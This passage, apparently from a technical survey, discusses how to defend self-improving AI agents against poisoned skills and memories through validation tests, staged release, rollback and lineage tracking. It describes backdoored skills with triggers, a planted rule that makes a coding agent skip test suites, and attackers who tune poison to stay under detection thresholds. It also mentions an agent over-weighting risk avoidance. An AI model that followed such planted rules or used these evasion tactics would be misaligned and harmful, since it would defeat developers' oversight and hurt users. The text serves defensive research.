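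Debate roughly halved the attack's success rate, which is useful, but the attack remains serious. Wang and colleagues did not combine the two checks, adapt the attack to them, or report how many good lessons the checks rejected.

The search did worse than a simple calculation would suggest. If an odd method works on only one ordinary task in ten, it has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding on all five of five tasks chosen at random. This calculation assumes that somebody tries the method on those tasks and counts the failures. In the experiment, the agent instead had to weigh the wider cases against vivid stories of catastrophe, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it still sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding risk.

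Several systems run tasks with a new skill and count the successes or errors. *VeriSkill* (2026), which develops skills for checking that programs are correct, first tries a candidate on new cases with the same kind of failure, then on a separate validation set, where it must improve the success rate. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), a system for answering questions about company filings, also keeps a protected set of questions that earlier skills answered correctly. A new skill must not cause any errors on these questions. It must also stay inactive on questions outside its scope, which directly tests for overgeneralisation.

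*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) provides a statistical guarantee for one such procedure. If the test tasks are a sample of users' real tasks, the designer can limit the probability of adopting a change whose true gain falls below a stated minimum, which protects against lucky results. But the gain is measured over users' tasks in general, so a rule that helps with most tasks and harms a rare one could still qualify.

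Strict tests also have a drawback. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) points out that a new rule can do worse on old tasks because changed circumstances have made the old rule outdated. A system that forbids any loss on old tasks would keep the outdated rule.

### Releasing a skill slowly and taking it back

A developer can also limit the damage from a bad skill by giving it to a few agents first, comparing their work with other agents' work, and extending the release only if nothing goes wrong. Software companies commonly release updates this way. SkillClaw, the shared skill system that Chen and colleagues poisoned, takes only part of this precaution. It runs the old and new versions overnight on the previous day's tasks, in users' idle environments, and then sends the accepted version to every agent at once (*SkillClaw*, 2026).

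A staged release would cover many more tasks than an ordinary test. If library updates make up 1% of the coding agent's work, a random sample of 50 tasks has about a 40% chance of including one. A first stage of 500 tasks would almost certainly include at least one. The wider coverage helps against a rule that applies to ordinary work, provided someone notices the harm. It helps much less against an attacker who controls the trigger and can wait until every agent has the skill. There seem to be no published tests of staged release against planted experience.

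To restore an earlier version of a skill, the developer must have kept it. *WikiSkill* (2026) returns to the last accepted set of skills whenever a change fails validation, and logs the exact edit, its score and the decision. *R² Flow* (2026) also reverses updates that fail its tests, and *FINSKILLOPS* stores each version with the failures that prompted it. An investigator who finds a harmful rule months later could use such records to see when it was added.

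Restoring an old skill does not remove what the agent learned while using the new one. The trajectories from that period remain in the store, and the agent could derive the same rule from them again. The developer needs lineage records to find and remove them. If the agent has trained on those trajectories, the developer would also need to restore its earlier weights.

### Poison that passes the tests

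Researchers found the main weakness of behavioural tests in older machine-learning systems. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) notes that defences like RONI assume corrupt data changes performance on the test set, but poisoning need not do so. An attacker who wants an email filter to misclassify one particular email may hardly change its overall accuracy. A later version of RONI tested for damage to specific targets, but *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that the defender then has to know the attacker's targets in advance.

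Backdoored skills present the same difficulty. Lin and colleagues' poisoned skills barely affected accuracy on tasks without the trigger. When the attacker wanted the agent to add something to a correct answer, accuracy with the trigger was at most 3.3 points lower than without it, so a defender who measured only accuracy would have missed the attack even if the test tasks had included the trigger.

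A harmful rule can even improve an agent's score. *R² Flow* compares versions on cost and speed as well as success. That comparison might catch OEP's lesson about checking the weather before every booking, which wastes steps but rarely spoils the task. But a coding agent with a planted rule to skip a slow test suite finishes sooner and uses less computing power, so it gets the better score if all the library updates in the test happen to be sound. Noor and Jiang's overly broad security rule would also have passed tests of security and of unrelated tasks.

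Finding small effects takes many runs, because an agent doesn't behave the same way every time. If a note raises the chance of an untested merge from 5% to 15%, a defender needs about 140 runs with the note and 140 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Testing each of 1,000 entries on 50 tasks, with only three repetitions, would take 150,000 runs. Each run also needs a safe copy of the agent's environment, so that a replay doesn't send a real email or make a second payment. Defenders will probably have to reserve full replays for skills, which affect many tasks, and for entries that influence risky actions.

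An attacker can also aim to stay below the threshold. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes attackers who estimated the damage RONI would measure and made poisoned examples intended to keep it below that level. RONI still caught some of these examples because the attackers had only a sample of the training data and sometimes underestimated the damage. If the threshold was lowered, the attackers could reduce the measured effect further.

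Attackers who target agents can automate this work. Lin and colleagues' attacker already tests each revision of the poison on a substitute agent and accepts or rejects it based on the result. In those experiments, the attacker did not try to pass a defender's tests, but it could add that requirement if the test tasks were public. Keeping the tasks secret or replacing them regularly makes this harder. SkillClaw draws fresh tasks from users' recent work, but this is risky because the attacker may be one of those users.

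For the coding agent, a defender could put a few deliberately broken library updates among the secret test tasks. An agent that had learned to skip the tests would merge these updates, which would lower its ordinary success score. But the defender would have to think of including library updates, and the attacker could choose any other kind of change that the agent normally tests.
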